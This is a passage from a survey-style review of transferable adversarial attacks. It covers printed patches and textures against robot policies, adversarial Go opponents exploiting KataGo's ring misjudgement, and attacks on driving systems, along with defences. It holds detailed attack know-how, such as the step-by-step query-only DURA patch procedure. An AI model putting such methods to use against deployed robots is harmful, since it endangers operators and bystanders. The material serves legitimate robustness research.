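In 87% of the failures with the RMS patch, the robot had handled the first object correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can move the patch to choose which object the robot fails to handle. The evidence is good for most of the policies but weaker for π0, which also failed to handle the first object in more than a third of its failures.

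The experiment had no random control. The robot normally reaches the second object last, so any disturbance that builds up over the attempt would tend to cause failures at that object. A fuller test would put the patch under the first object and check whether the robot could still handle the second.

### Other attacks under the same conditions

Liu and colleagues adapted several earlier attacks to FastWAM, using the same demonstrations, patch size and placement. This table compares three of them with the RMS patch.

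| Policy | Random | TAPDreamer | PASA-KV | DRIFT | RMS patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 62.25% | 41.5% | 36.0% | 40.75% | 35.25% |
| LaWAM | 92.25% | 88.5% | 76.0% | 56.0% | 41.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 86.0% | 82.0% | 76.25% | 45.0% | 41.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 87.5% | 84.75% | 81.25% | 55.25% | 49.25% |
| π0 | 76.25% | 74.5% | 72.75% | 34.75% | 24.25% |

An attack's success on the surrogate is a poor guide to how well it will transfer. PASA-KV and the RMS patch did almost equal damage to FastWAM, but their results on π0 were 48 points apart. TAPDreamer's patch was at most 4 points more damaging than random colours on the uninspected policies. These weak transfers also show that an optimised patch under the object isn't enough by itself to cause widespread failure.

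The attacks target different parts of FastWAM. TAPDreamer changes the output of the image encoder, and PASA-KV changes features inside the video network. DRIFT and Liu and colleagues' attack both target the end of the action expert, where the policy produces a movement. Policies with different encoders may represent an image differently, but if they perform the same task, they need to produce similar movements. Attacks on the final stage may therefore find patterns that matter to the task. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

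### When the encoder is shared

TAPDreamer transferred far better in its developers' own tests. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, exploited a public image encoder that several world action models share. They optimised a patch on six images from one task to move the encoder's output as far as possible, without using the rest of the policy.

| Target | Benchmark | No patch | Random patch | TAPDreamer |
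|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | LIBERO | 97.65% | 81.45% | 0% |
| DreamWAM, version without joint prediction | LIBERO | 97.5% | 84.55% | 1.45% |
| DreamWAM, version with joint prediction | LIBERO | 97.7% | 86.1% | 1.0% |
| Motus | RoboTwin | 86.62% | 82.4% | 10.6% |

The attacker had full access to the encoder, so this is partly a white-box attack. Like the attacks on OpenVLA's descendants, it succeeded by targeting components that the surrogate and target shared.

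Lu, Jiang and colleagues traced how a patch covering 6.5% of the input could disrupt the whole image. The encoder has an attention layer, which lets each part of the image draw on information from other parts. With a random patch, only 1.3% of the change in the encoder's output lay outside the patch's area, compared with 79% for the optimised patch. The optimised patch also changed the output in nearly the same way in every scene, which helps explain why it worked on so many tasks.

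The patch's effect depended heavily on its position, however. In the upper-left corner of the camera image, it reduced FastWAM's success rate to zero, but in the other corners the success rate was 93.5% to 95%, about the same as with random patches there. New patches optimised for each corner again reduced success to zero. In Liu and colleagues' scenes, the patch has no fixed position in the image, which probably explains why their version of TAPDreamer was much weaker even on FastWAM. The corner results also show why their own placement test needed patches optimised for the other positions.

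### DRIFT and PASA-KV in their own papers

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) placed a small patch over the gripper in the wrist camera's image. π0 generates actions in ten denoising steps, and DRIFT targets only the first, because an error there affects all the later ones. The attack broke 99.8% of the attempts that π0 would otherwise have completed. Attacking the first three steps together broke only 77.5%, because colour changes that increase the error at one step can reduce it at another.

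DRIFT hardly transferred between two closely related policies. A patch made on π0 broke 8.9% of π0.5's otherwise successful attempts, compared with 6.5% for a random patch of the same size. A patch made on π0.5 broke 24.7% of π0's, but that test had no random patch of the same size for comparison. Tae and Lee conclude that an effective attack needs access to the gradients of the policy it targets.

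Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this conclusion is too broad. Their version of DRIFT, made on FastWAM, reduced π0's success rate to 34.75%, 42 percentage points below the random control. The patch was under the object and visible to both cameras, whereas Tae and Lee's covered a fixed part of one camera's image. The surrogate was also different, so it isn't clear which change made the attack transfer.

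PASA-KV provides an even sharper contrast. On LIBERO-Long, FastWAM's success rate fell from 92.4% to 0% under attack, but Cosmos Policy's fell only from 96.8% to 89.2%. Wu and colleagues used short trial attacks to find the video layers whose features most affected the action expert, then optimised a patch against those layers. They made a separate patch for each policy, so their main results concern white-box attacks, not transfer.

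In Liu and colleagues' tests on the same suite, a random patch under the object reduced Cosmos Policy's success rate from 94% to 68%, and the patch made on FastWAM reduced it to 10%. A random patch under the object therefore did more harm than a white-box patch away from the objects. This comparison is rough because the patches differed in size and Wu and colleagues ran Cosmos Policy with fewer denoising steps. Still, an operator who tests a policy only with patches in the corner of the image could badly overestimate its robustness.

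Each of these teams found its own attack strongest, or tied for strongest, in its own tests. We should be cautious about ranking the methods, because a team's adapted version of a rival attack may be weaker than the original.

### Why earlier results on π0 are not comparable

The patches that Lu and colleagues made on OpenVLA with their UPA-RFAS attack left π0 with a success rate of at least 83.5%. Liu and colleagues' version of the attack, made on FastWAM, left it at 49%. This difference does not necessarily mean that FastWAM is a better surrogate for π0 than OpenVLA.

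But the placement and rendering also changed. Lu and colleagues pasted a patch into the camera image, while Liu and colleagues put one under the object and rendered it in the simulator from each camera's viewpoint. In Liu and colleagues' setting, even a patch of random colours reduced π0's success rate to 76.25%, lower than any optimised patch did in Lu and colleagues' setting. We would need to run patches made on OpenVLA through Liu and colleagues' tests to know how much the choice of surrogate contributed.

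The new results show that π0's earlier resistance was not a general immunity to patches from other families. Liu and colleagues used a single surrogate and didn't include a close relative of π0 for comparison, so their results don't show that transfer between families is now as easy as transfer within one.

### Textures painted on the objects

An attacker can also change the appearance of the object. Dai and colleagues optimised a texture for a bowl or plate and used it across all ten tasks in a suite. When the attacker had full access to the target policy, these textures reduced the average success rate of OpenVLA and π0.5 from 90% to 48.4%, while textures of random noise left it at about 81%. The comparison with random noise again matters most for particular objects. On one suite, painting noise on the bowl reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 84% to 53%.

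Dai and colleagues report that their textures also transfer to other models without further optimisation. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, designed theirs to transfer. They set colours only at the corners of the triangles that make up the object's 3D model and blend the colours in between. They argue that this makes the patterns smoother and so less likely to overfit the surrogate.

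A painted object solves the attacker's placement problem because the pattern moves with the object when the robot moves it. Liu and colleagues' patch stays on the table, but it works with different objects without a new texture for each one.

### Tests on real robots

Liu and colleagues printed both of their patches and report that each disrupted a real robot's work. Their one-paragraph account gives no success rates, number of attempts or random control, and leaves the details to supplementary material. It doesn't identify the robot's policy either, so it isn't evidence that the patches transfer outside simulation.

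Wu and colleagues report that a real robot arm failed all ten attempts at each of three tasks under their strongest patch. They made the patch on the robot's own policy and inserted it digitally into the camera image. The result shows that a white-box attack can make a real arm fail, but not that an attacker could do the same with a printed patch or one made on a surrogate policy.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues come closest to a real-world transfer test. Their robot had to pick up a banana and put it in a bowl, with 50 attempts per condition. The patch reduced FastWAM's success rate from 92% to 0% and, unchanged, reduced DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%. They show the robot working with a plain white patch as a control but give no success rate for it. Their ethics statement describes all the experiments as simulations in which they altered the input images, so it is unclear whether they ever put a physical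 patch in front of the real robot's camera.

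## Go programs beaten by an opponent trained against another program

The attackers described so far changed a policy's numerical inputs or the appearance of objects in front of its camera. An attacker who shares an environment with the target can instead cause mistakes through their own actions, such as cutting in front of a self-driving car or choosing where to place a Go stone. An adversarial policy is a policy trained to make a particular target fail through such actions. The attack transfers if the same adversarial policy also defeats a target it wasn't trained against.

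### An opponent that wins by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers to beat simulated humanoids in two-player games. In one game, a runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. Both had learnt by self-play, in which policies improve by playing against earlier versions of each other. The attacker controls the blocker and can play any number of games against the runner, but can't see the runner's weights. Since the runner has stopped learning, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and train a new blocker with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The blocker gets a positive reward if it wins and a negative one if it loses or draws.

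The adversarial blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay on the ground in contorted positions throughout each game, and the runner fell over without being touched. The blocker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the runner.

Two controls show that the contortions mattered. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the runner's readings of the blocker's position with fixed values. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78% of games, but won 99% against the adversary. The adversarial blocker therefore won by changing what the runner observed, much as a perturbation does.

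The attack was much weaker in sumo matches between four-legged robots than between humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker controlling fewer inputs, 15 joint positions instead of 24. That agrees with the linear account, in which more inputs give an attacker more influence, but the difference could also arise because four-legged robots are harder to topple.

When the team retrained the runner against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary then beat the retrained runner and also beat the original. But it won by lying in the way and tripping the runner, which might work on almost any runner, so its success against both is poor evidence that the two networks share a weakness.

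### What the attacker needed from KataGo

These humanoids were not skilled athletes, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of ability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

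KataGo's network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses these outputs in a tree search of possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human once it uses more than 128 visits per move.

The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see its weights. Wang and colleagues call this "gray-box" access, although the attacker queries the target itself and needs no surrogate. The training works as follows:

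1. Start with a small network with random weights and have it play against KataGo.
2. On the adversary's turns, run a tree search in which the adversary's network proposes its own moves and KataGo's network predicts KataGo's replies.
3. Train only on the adversary's moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of copying it.
4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo and switch to a later one whenever the adversary wins more than half its games. After reaching the latest version, gradually increase KataGo's search to 131,072 visits.

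The first adversary learnt to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The team then wrote a rule that limits when KataGo may pass, and the adversary lost every game against the protected version. A second adversary, trained against that version, found a different weakness that was much harder to remove. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

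### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

The second adversary starts by building a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and its stones form a ring around the group. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. Wang and colleagues call this a cyclic attack. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The team's Go expert judged that a player with a few months' experience might have found the moves to save the ring.

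The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary is otherwise a bad Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and a public Go server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Like a random control, this weakness rules out another explanation, that KataGo lost to a generally stronger opponent.

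David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that its network passes information about liberties from stone to stone without detecting when it has gone all the way round a ring. The network would then count the same liberties several times and evaluate the ring as safe. Wang and colleagues found that breaking a ring by changing a single stone can greatly alter KataGo's evaluation, even when the change hardly affects the state of the game. The differences within the network were concentrated in a few channels of its 26th layer. This supports the view that KataGo has a specific problem with rings, but doesn't show that it counts liberties more than once.

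### The same adversary against two other programs

Wang and colleagues then had the adversary play two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so these predictions were often wrong.

| Target | Target's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
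| KataGo | 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 visits | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts | 142 | 3.5% |

The adversary won 8 games against Leela Zero and 5 against ELF OpenGo. Its win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits was about 16 times its rate against Leela Zero and about 28 times its rate against ELF OpenGo. The two programs' extra search can't explain most of this gap, since KataGo lost far more often even when it searched much more than either of them. Because the adversary won so few games, its true win rates are uncertain, plausibly from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and from 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo.

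These low rates still count as transfer. Even the best human players almost never beat such programs, so a player of beginner's strength should win practically no games. The test lacked the best control, which would have been another program of beginner's strength playing the same two targets. As the closest substitute, Wang and colleagues tried simple strategies on KataGo, such as playing random moves around the edge or mirroring the opponent, and none worked well once KataGo used even four visits.

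A 6% win rate matters more when the attacker can try many times. If games are independent, an attacker who plays 20 games has about a 71% chance of beating Leela Zero at least once, and about a 51% chance of beating ELF OpenGo. Win rates this low wouldn't win the attacker many tournaments, but they would be serious in a setting where one failure could cause great harm.

### A person can transfer the strategy better

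The other programs are also more vulnerable than the adversary's results suggest. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learnt to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest program then available on the KGS server. In further games, the expert beat it even after giving it nine stones, a head start that would let a human professional win almost every game against any opponent.

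JBXKata005 is a customised version of KataGo, so those games don't show transfer to an unrelated program. But the expert also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other people have used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, whose code is private. There are no win rates for these other programs, so we know people can beat them this way but not how reliably.

The weakness therefore seems to be much more common among Go programs than the adversary's results suggest. A person who understands the attack can adjust to unexpected moves, whereas the adversary learnt to exploit KataGo's particular responses.

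The cyclic adversary probably also lost games because it mispredicted Leela Zero's moves. The earlier adversary, which relied on KataGo passing, won only 15% of games against KataGo at eight visits when its search ignored KataGo's search, but 88% when its search took KataGo's into account. Letting the cyclic adversary use Leela Zero's network for its predictions would show how much of the loss in transfer comes from mistaken predictions.

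Transfer can be weak even between versions of KataGo. Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary further against a version from May 2023 until it won 47% of games. It then won 12.75% of games against a KataGo network with a different design, and its win rate against the original version had fallen from 97.3% to 55.8%.

One very early version of KataGo was surprisingly hard for the later adversary to beat, although it was much weaker than the versions that lost. Wang and colleagues suspect that it plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, and that some of these happen to save the threatened group. On the simulated Hopper robot, the weakest policy nearly always failed in states where the steadier policies failed. In Go, however, the attacker needs the target to play moves that help build the trap, and a weak player may not play them.

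### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games at 1,600 visits. After the further training described above, the adversary won again, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo, whose training had included more of these positions. They also tried a more thorough defence, which they repeated for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and then they trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. This table shows how often a new cyclic adversary beat each defended version.

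| Defended program | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |

In each case, training the adversary took at most 26% as much computing as training the defended program. The defences made attacks harder, since the original adversary had won 97% of games against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits.

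Retraining worked far better against attacks that could not change. The version from the ninth round usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. A transferred adversary is fixed unless the attacker can keep training it against the target.

The new adversaries often succeeded with small variations, such as a larger ring or a different arrangement of stones inside it. A human can find the correct defence to these variations just as easily. KataGo had evidently learnt to handle certain kinds of ring without learning a general rule about rings.

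Most of the adversaries had started from the original cyclic one, which might explain why they kept attacking with rings. To check this, the team took an early adversary that had not yet learnt the cyclic attack and trained it against the version from the ninth round. It still learnt a cyclic attack, winning 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Rings are therefore a persistent weakness, but not the only one. When the same early adversary was trained against KataGo's December 2023 version, it learnt a new attack that made KataGo give away two stones needlessly, and it won 91% of games at 512 visits.

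### Does the weakness come from the type of network?

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, whose layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points. Wu proposed that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large groups. A transformer doesn't have this limitation, because each point can draw on information from anywhere on the board.

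Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer and trained it only on games it played against itself. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. This is close to the adversary's win rate against ELF OpenGo, but less impressive because the transformer needs far more search than that to play at a top human level.

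After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. This result doesn't measure transfer, since the adversary had trained against its target, but it does show that changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness. The further training took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer program.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and that self-play remains a likely candidate. If both players in the training games misjudge rings in the same way, neither learns to exploit the other's mistake. Rings are also rare in normal play, so the network trains on few of them.

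Retraining provides some evidence against the simplest version of the self-play explanation, which is that the network saw too few games decided by rings. It supplied many such games, yet the weakness remained. A lack of examples may explain how the problem arose, but not why the network generalises so poorly from the examples it gets. The transformer's training also closely followed KataGo's apart from the network, so the two programs share more than self-play. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that the fault lies in deep learning more generally. Training a strong program against a varied population of opponents would test the self-play explanation more directly.

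The Go programs share a tendency to misjudge rings of stones, and a person can exploit it. This differs from the transfer of pixel perturbations between Atari agents, where for most perturbations nobody can say what the networks have in common.

### Attackers who don't take part in the game

An attacker may not be able to play as the target's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents that belong to neither side but share the environment, such as neutral soldiers in the video game StarCraft II or other cars on a road. These agents have no access to the target's rewards and see only part of the environment. At the end of each episode, the attacker learns whether the target failed and what state the target was in.

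To work out which actions helped, a second network estimates a reward for each step from what the neutral agents observed. Its training loss is

(R − Σ r̂ₜ)²,

where R is the attacker's reward for the whole episode and r̂ₜ is the estimate for step t. If R is 10 and the estimates add up to 7, the loss is 9. The neutral agents then learn from the estimated rewards.

On four StarCraft II maps, the targets' win rates fell from 95–100% to 0–10%. In a driving simulator, success fell from 100% to 12% on a motorway and from 72% to 28% at a junction. These comparisons have no control in which the neutral agents move at random, and three extra cars driving erratically might cause many accidents even without training.

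Peng and colleagues trained separate neutral agents for each map and road against the same targets the agents had to defeat, so we can't tell from the results whether these agents would also defeat targets trained with another learning algorithm.

### Traffic scenes made for one driving system

*AdvSim* (2021) tested transfer between driving systems with adversarial traffic scenes, in which other vehicles move in ways that cause trouble for the system. It generated scenes against each of four systems (IL, NMP, PLT and P3) and ran them on all four. The table shows how far each system's path was from a human driver's after five seconds. A larger distance does not necessarily mean a collision.

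| System tested | Scenes made against IL | Scenes made against NMP | Scenes made against PLT | Scenes made against P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 10.77 | 8.41 | 8.00 | 8.37 |
| NMP | 10.52 | 13.24 | 9.91 | 10.76 |
| PLT | 5.20 | 5.21 | 7.32 | 5.23 |
| P3 | 5.15 | 5.11 | 5.19 | 6.63 |

Every system departed furthest from the human driver's path in scenes made against it. For PLT and P3, it hardly mattered which of the other systems the attacker had used. PLT's result was between 5.20 and 5.23 in all three cases. That might be close to its normal distance from the human path, but without results for unaltered traffic, we can't tell whether the transferred scenes affected it.

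Even if several systems crash in the same scene, they may not share a weakness, because the scene might be too difficult for any driver. This is a concern for methods like *Challenger* (2025), which selects scenes by how a surrogate driving model performs in them and then tests other models. In Go, amateurs could beat the adversary, so the programs were making avoidable mistakes. The equivalent test for traffic would be whether a careful human can drive through the scene safely.

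*AdvDiffuser* (2024) offers a partial substitute, a planner that follows hand-written rules. This planner had the lowest collision rate of those tested against several learned attackers, so at least some of the collisions were avoidable. *AdvDiffuser* points out that the rule-based planner has little in common with the neural ones, which would make attacks on them less likely to transfer to it. But it may also just drive more safely. Comparing the planners' collision rates in ordinary traffic would help separate the two explanations.

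## What hiding a policy's internals protects against

An operator might fine-tune a robot policy to sort parcels and keep its weights on a private server. Unless the weights leak, an attacker can't compute gradients on that policy, which rules out a white-box attack. Other attacks may still be possible, depending on what else the attacker can get.

### What an attacker can get without the weights

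If the policy descends from a public base model, secrecy hides only the changes made in fine-tuning, and these may be too small to stop a transfer attack. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a patch made on OpenVLA nearly disabled one of its descendants. Keeping the base model's name secret as well helps somewhat, because patches made on PaliGemma did no more harm to OpenVLA than noise did. But an attacker who doesn't know the base model can make a patch for each popular one and try them all.

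A public vision encoder is nearly as useful to an attacker. If the operator leaves it unchanged, the attacker has white-box access to the first stage of the policy. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* measures how much damage this access allows, using average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites. Its attack, EDPA, changes the encoder's image features and their similarity to the words of the instruction, without using the language model or action head.

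| Policy | No patch | Random patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25% | 47% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3% | 14% | 65% |
| π0 | 15% | 19% | 46% |

The team made each patch on the target's own encoder, so the results apply to an attacker who knows that encoder exactly. For the two policies with a wrist camera, the team pasted a separate patch into each camera's image, which an attacker couldn't do with a single printed patch. If an operator fine-tunes the encoder privately, an attacker has to make the patch on the public version and rely on it transferring.

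An attacker can use public training data to train a surrogate and can use its images to optimise a patch. Keeping the data private may not stop an attacker who has a related model, since Pang and colleagues' patches worked just as well on OpenVLA when made with unrelated robot images. Privacy may still weaken the attack, because Lu and colleagues' patches did the most damage on the suite used to fine-tune the surrogate.

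An attacker with a simulator of the task can train surrogates and test patches before going near the robot. If the simulator is private, the attacker has only recordings, which were enough for Inkawhich and colleagues to build effective imitators of Atari agents. But those recordings contained the exact frames the target received, whereas a bystander's video of a robot shows the scene from another angle and omits the motor commands. Encrypting the camera feed and the commands therefore protects against imitation in a way that hiding the weights doesn't.

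An attacker may not need much footage. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) made a fixed patch from the opening part of a robot's run, and it significantly reduced success over the rest of the run. But they used the model's attention maps to place the patch, so an attacker without the weights would need to get this information from a surrogate.

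### Making a patch from the robot's actions alone

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, developed DURA, a query attack that needs only the actions a policy chooses. The attacker chooses an action, such as staying still, and looks for a patch that makes the robot take it in many different scenes. DURA searches with a diffusion model, which also keeps the patch looking like an ordinary picture:

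1. Compress an ordinary picture into the diffusion model's internal representation and partly cover it with noise.
2. Remove a little of the noise, while pulling the result towards what the original picture would have become.
3. Make 2,048 random variations, turn each into a patch and paste it into the same set of camera images.
4. Send the images to the policy and measure how far its actions are from the chosen one.
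5. Move the patch towards the variations that produced the closest actions, then return to step 2, for 100 updates in total.

Step 5 replaces the gradient with an estimate,

g = (1/K) Σ (Lₖ − b)·c·εₖ,

where K is the number of variations, εₖ is the random change in variation k, Lₖ is its loss, b is a reference loss and c is a positive constant set by the noise level. Suppose the attacker tries only two variations, ε and −ε, with losses of 0.8 and 1.2, and b is 1. The estimate is then −0.2cε. The attacker subtracts a multiple of g from the patch's representation, which moves it in the direction of ε, the variation with the lower loss.

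Han and colleagues tested DURA on OpenVLA and on π0-FAST, a version of π0 that represents movements as tokens. The table gives average failure rates on LIBERO. TMA is the earlier attack that targets a chosen action, adapted here to use queries.

| Patch | OpenVLA, made with simulated data | OpenVLA, made with real-world data | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 39.5% | 20.8% |
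| TMA with queries | 42.3% | 39.3% | 31.3% |
| DURA with queries | 86.0% | 79.3% | 100% |
| DURA with the weights | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On π0-FAST, the query attack did as well as the white-box version. On OpenVLA, the query attack, which works without the weights, did 14 to 21 points worse than the white-box version. However, an ordinary picture was enough to cause many of OpenVLA's failures. On the Long suite, the picture made it fail 67% of the time, compared with 80% for the query patch made with simulated data and 74% for the one made with real-world data.

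The OpenVLA results also involve some transfer, because Han and colleagues made patches on one version of the model and tested them on versions fine-tuned for different suites. An attacker could similarly make a patch by querying a public service, then use it on a private robot whose policy is derived from the same model.

DURA also gave the attacker considerable control over the robot. OpenVLA's movements matched the attacker's chosen action in 67.3% of steps under the query attack and 82.0% under the white-box attack, compared with 25.0% without a patch.

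This takes 204,800 queries for 100 updates, at 2,048 per update, whereas NIST reports that attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000. The true number may be higher, since the attacker tests each variation on a whole batch of images. If a batch has 16 images, as in Han and colleagues' timing tests, the policy has to choose about 3.3 million actions.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured about 0.27 seconds per action for OpenVLA on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, 204,800 actions take 15 hours and 3.3 million take 10 days, if the policy handles one image at a time. Fewer queries make a weaker patch. In a separate test, cutting the number of queries to 12,800 lowered the failure rate from 100% to 49%.

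Han and colleagues also printed a patch and tested it on a real robot arm that was putting bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch was in view, continued when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. They give no success rate and don't say whether they made this patch by querying the policy or by using its weights, so we can't tell from this demonstration how well query attacks work on real robots.

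### When queries are better than transfer

Queries are most useful to an attacker who has no good surrogate. In Han and colleagues' tests, a UPA-RFAS patch, which is designed for transfer, made π0-FAST fail 26.0% of the time, only 5 percentage points more often than an ordinary picture did. Queries also suit attacks meant to cause a specific action better than transfer does, because targeted patches like those in *TRAP* transfer poorly even between related models.

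Transfer is the better choice when the attacker can't feed their own images to the policy, because a transferred patch can work on the first attempt. Someone who can only put objects in front of a warehouse robot would otherwise have to test each patch physically, and thousands of failed attempts would attract attention.

Besides hiding the weights, the operator can make query attacks harder by limiting the number of requests, and may detect them by checking logs for thousands of nearly identical images. Neither measure helps if the attacker can buy the robot and query its policy at home. An attacker could also make a patch on a surrogate and then improve it with queries. This might take far fewer queries than starting from an ordinary picture, but Han and colleagues did not test it.

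Han and colleagues had the weights of both targets but hid them from the attack. The transfer results for robots also come from policies that researchers could run themselves. The closest examples of attacks on somebody else's system targeted MetaMind's image classifier and the private Go program FineArt. A commercial robot may have private training data, extra sensors or a separate system that stops unusual movements, so we can't assume it would fail as often as the research models.

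### Training a policy to resist small changes

Tekgul tested two defences, SA-DQN training and Visual Foresight, on DQN agents. Visual Foresight predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions. If the agent would act very differently on the predicted frame, the defence treats this as an attack and uses the action for the predicted frame. This table gives Pong scores, which run from −21 to 21.

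| Attack | No defence | Visual Foresight | SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Universal perturbation, ε = 0.01 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | −19.9 | 21.0 | −14.6 |
| Universal perturbation, ε = 0.02 | −21.0 | −20.5 | −21.0 |

SA-DQN's developers trained the agent with a perturbation budget of 1/255, or about 0.004. It withstood perturbations more than twice that size but lost at five times that size. Training with larger budgets led to poor play. Visual Foresight handled FGSM, which changes the perturbation at every step, but failed against the universal perturbation in the table. This may be because a fixed pattern also appears in the earlier frames, so the prediction contains it too.

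Neither defence lowered the normal score in Pong, but in Freeway, SA-DQN lowered it from 34 to 30 and Visual Foresight to 32.

These were white-box attacks, and Tekgul left transfer to future work. Some of Korkmaz's transferred perturbations severely reduced the performance of agents trained in a similar way, even though Korkmaz hadn't adapted the attack to the defence. KataGo's retraining was similarly limited, as it worked against fixed opponents but not newly trained ones. A secret policy makes it harder for an attacker to train new opponents, so this kind of training may be more useful when the operator also keeps the policy secret and blocks queries.

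### Detecting an attack from the agent's actions

Tekgul also built a detector, AD³, that looks for unusual sequences of actions instead of unusual images. It first learns from recordings of normal games how likely each action is to follow another. During play, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·ln(p/q), to measure how far the current game departs from that pattern. Here p is an action's frequency in the current game and q is its normal frequency.

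Suppose an agent that has just moved up normally moves up again 90% of the time and down 10% of the time. If an attack changes both figures to 50%, the divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. AD³ raises an alarm if the divergence stays above a threshold for long enough.

In Pong, AD³ detected every attack without a false alarm across five kinds of perturbation and three learning algorithms. It also had perfect results in 12 of 15 Freeway tests. It did worse in Breakout because attacked games often ended after too few actions for it to detect the attack.

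The time AD³ takes is a serious problem for robots. One version ignores the first 400 steps and then watches for 200 more, but LIBERO tasks last at most 220 to 520 steps, depending on the suite. AD³ also works with a fixed list of actions, while many robot policies output continuous movements.

All of the attacks were white-box, but the detector uses only the agent's actions, so it might work equally well on transferred perturbations that disrupt those actions as much. Tekgul points out that an attacker who knows about AD³ could attack less often or use a few well-timed perturbations to lead the agent into a bad state, but did not test such an attacker. AD³ doesn't change how the agent plays until it raises an alarm, but the operator then needs something safe for the agent to do. In Pong, the agent avoided defeat by suspending the game, but if an alarm stops a robot, an attacker who wanted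 to stop it has succeeded.

### Fine-tuning the vision encoder

The team that developed EDPA also fine-tuned OpenVLA's encoder to ignore patches. If E is the encoder being trained, E₀ the original, v a clean image and v′ the same image with a patch, training minimises

½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖².

The first term keeps the features of clean images close to their original values, so the rest of the policy still works. The second moves the features of patched images towards the same values. Training uses EDPA patches from every stage of their optimisation and restarts the patch regularly, so the encoder doesn't learn to ignore only one patch. The table gives average failure rates over the four suites.

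| Patch | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 27% |
| Random | 47% | 27% |
| UPA | 97% | 61% |
| EDPA | 100% | 66% |
| UADA | 97% | 78% |

The defence removed almost all the harm from random patches and had little effect on normal performance. However, the policy still failed in most attempts under every optimised patch, and on the Long suite the failure rate under UADA fell only from 99.6% to 97.4%.

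*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* doesn't test patches made on a different model or patches designed to evade the defence. Private fine-tuning might help more against transfer, because it also makes the public encoder a worse surrogate for the policy. An experiment could measure this by making patches on the public encoder and comparing their effects on a policy fine-tuned to resist patches and on one fine-tuned normally.

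### Removing the patch from the image

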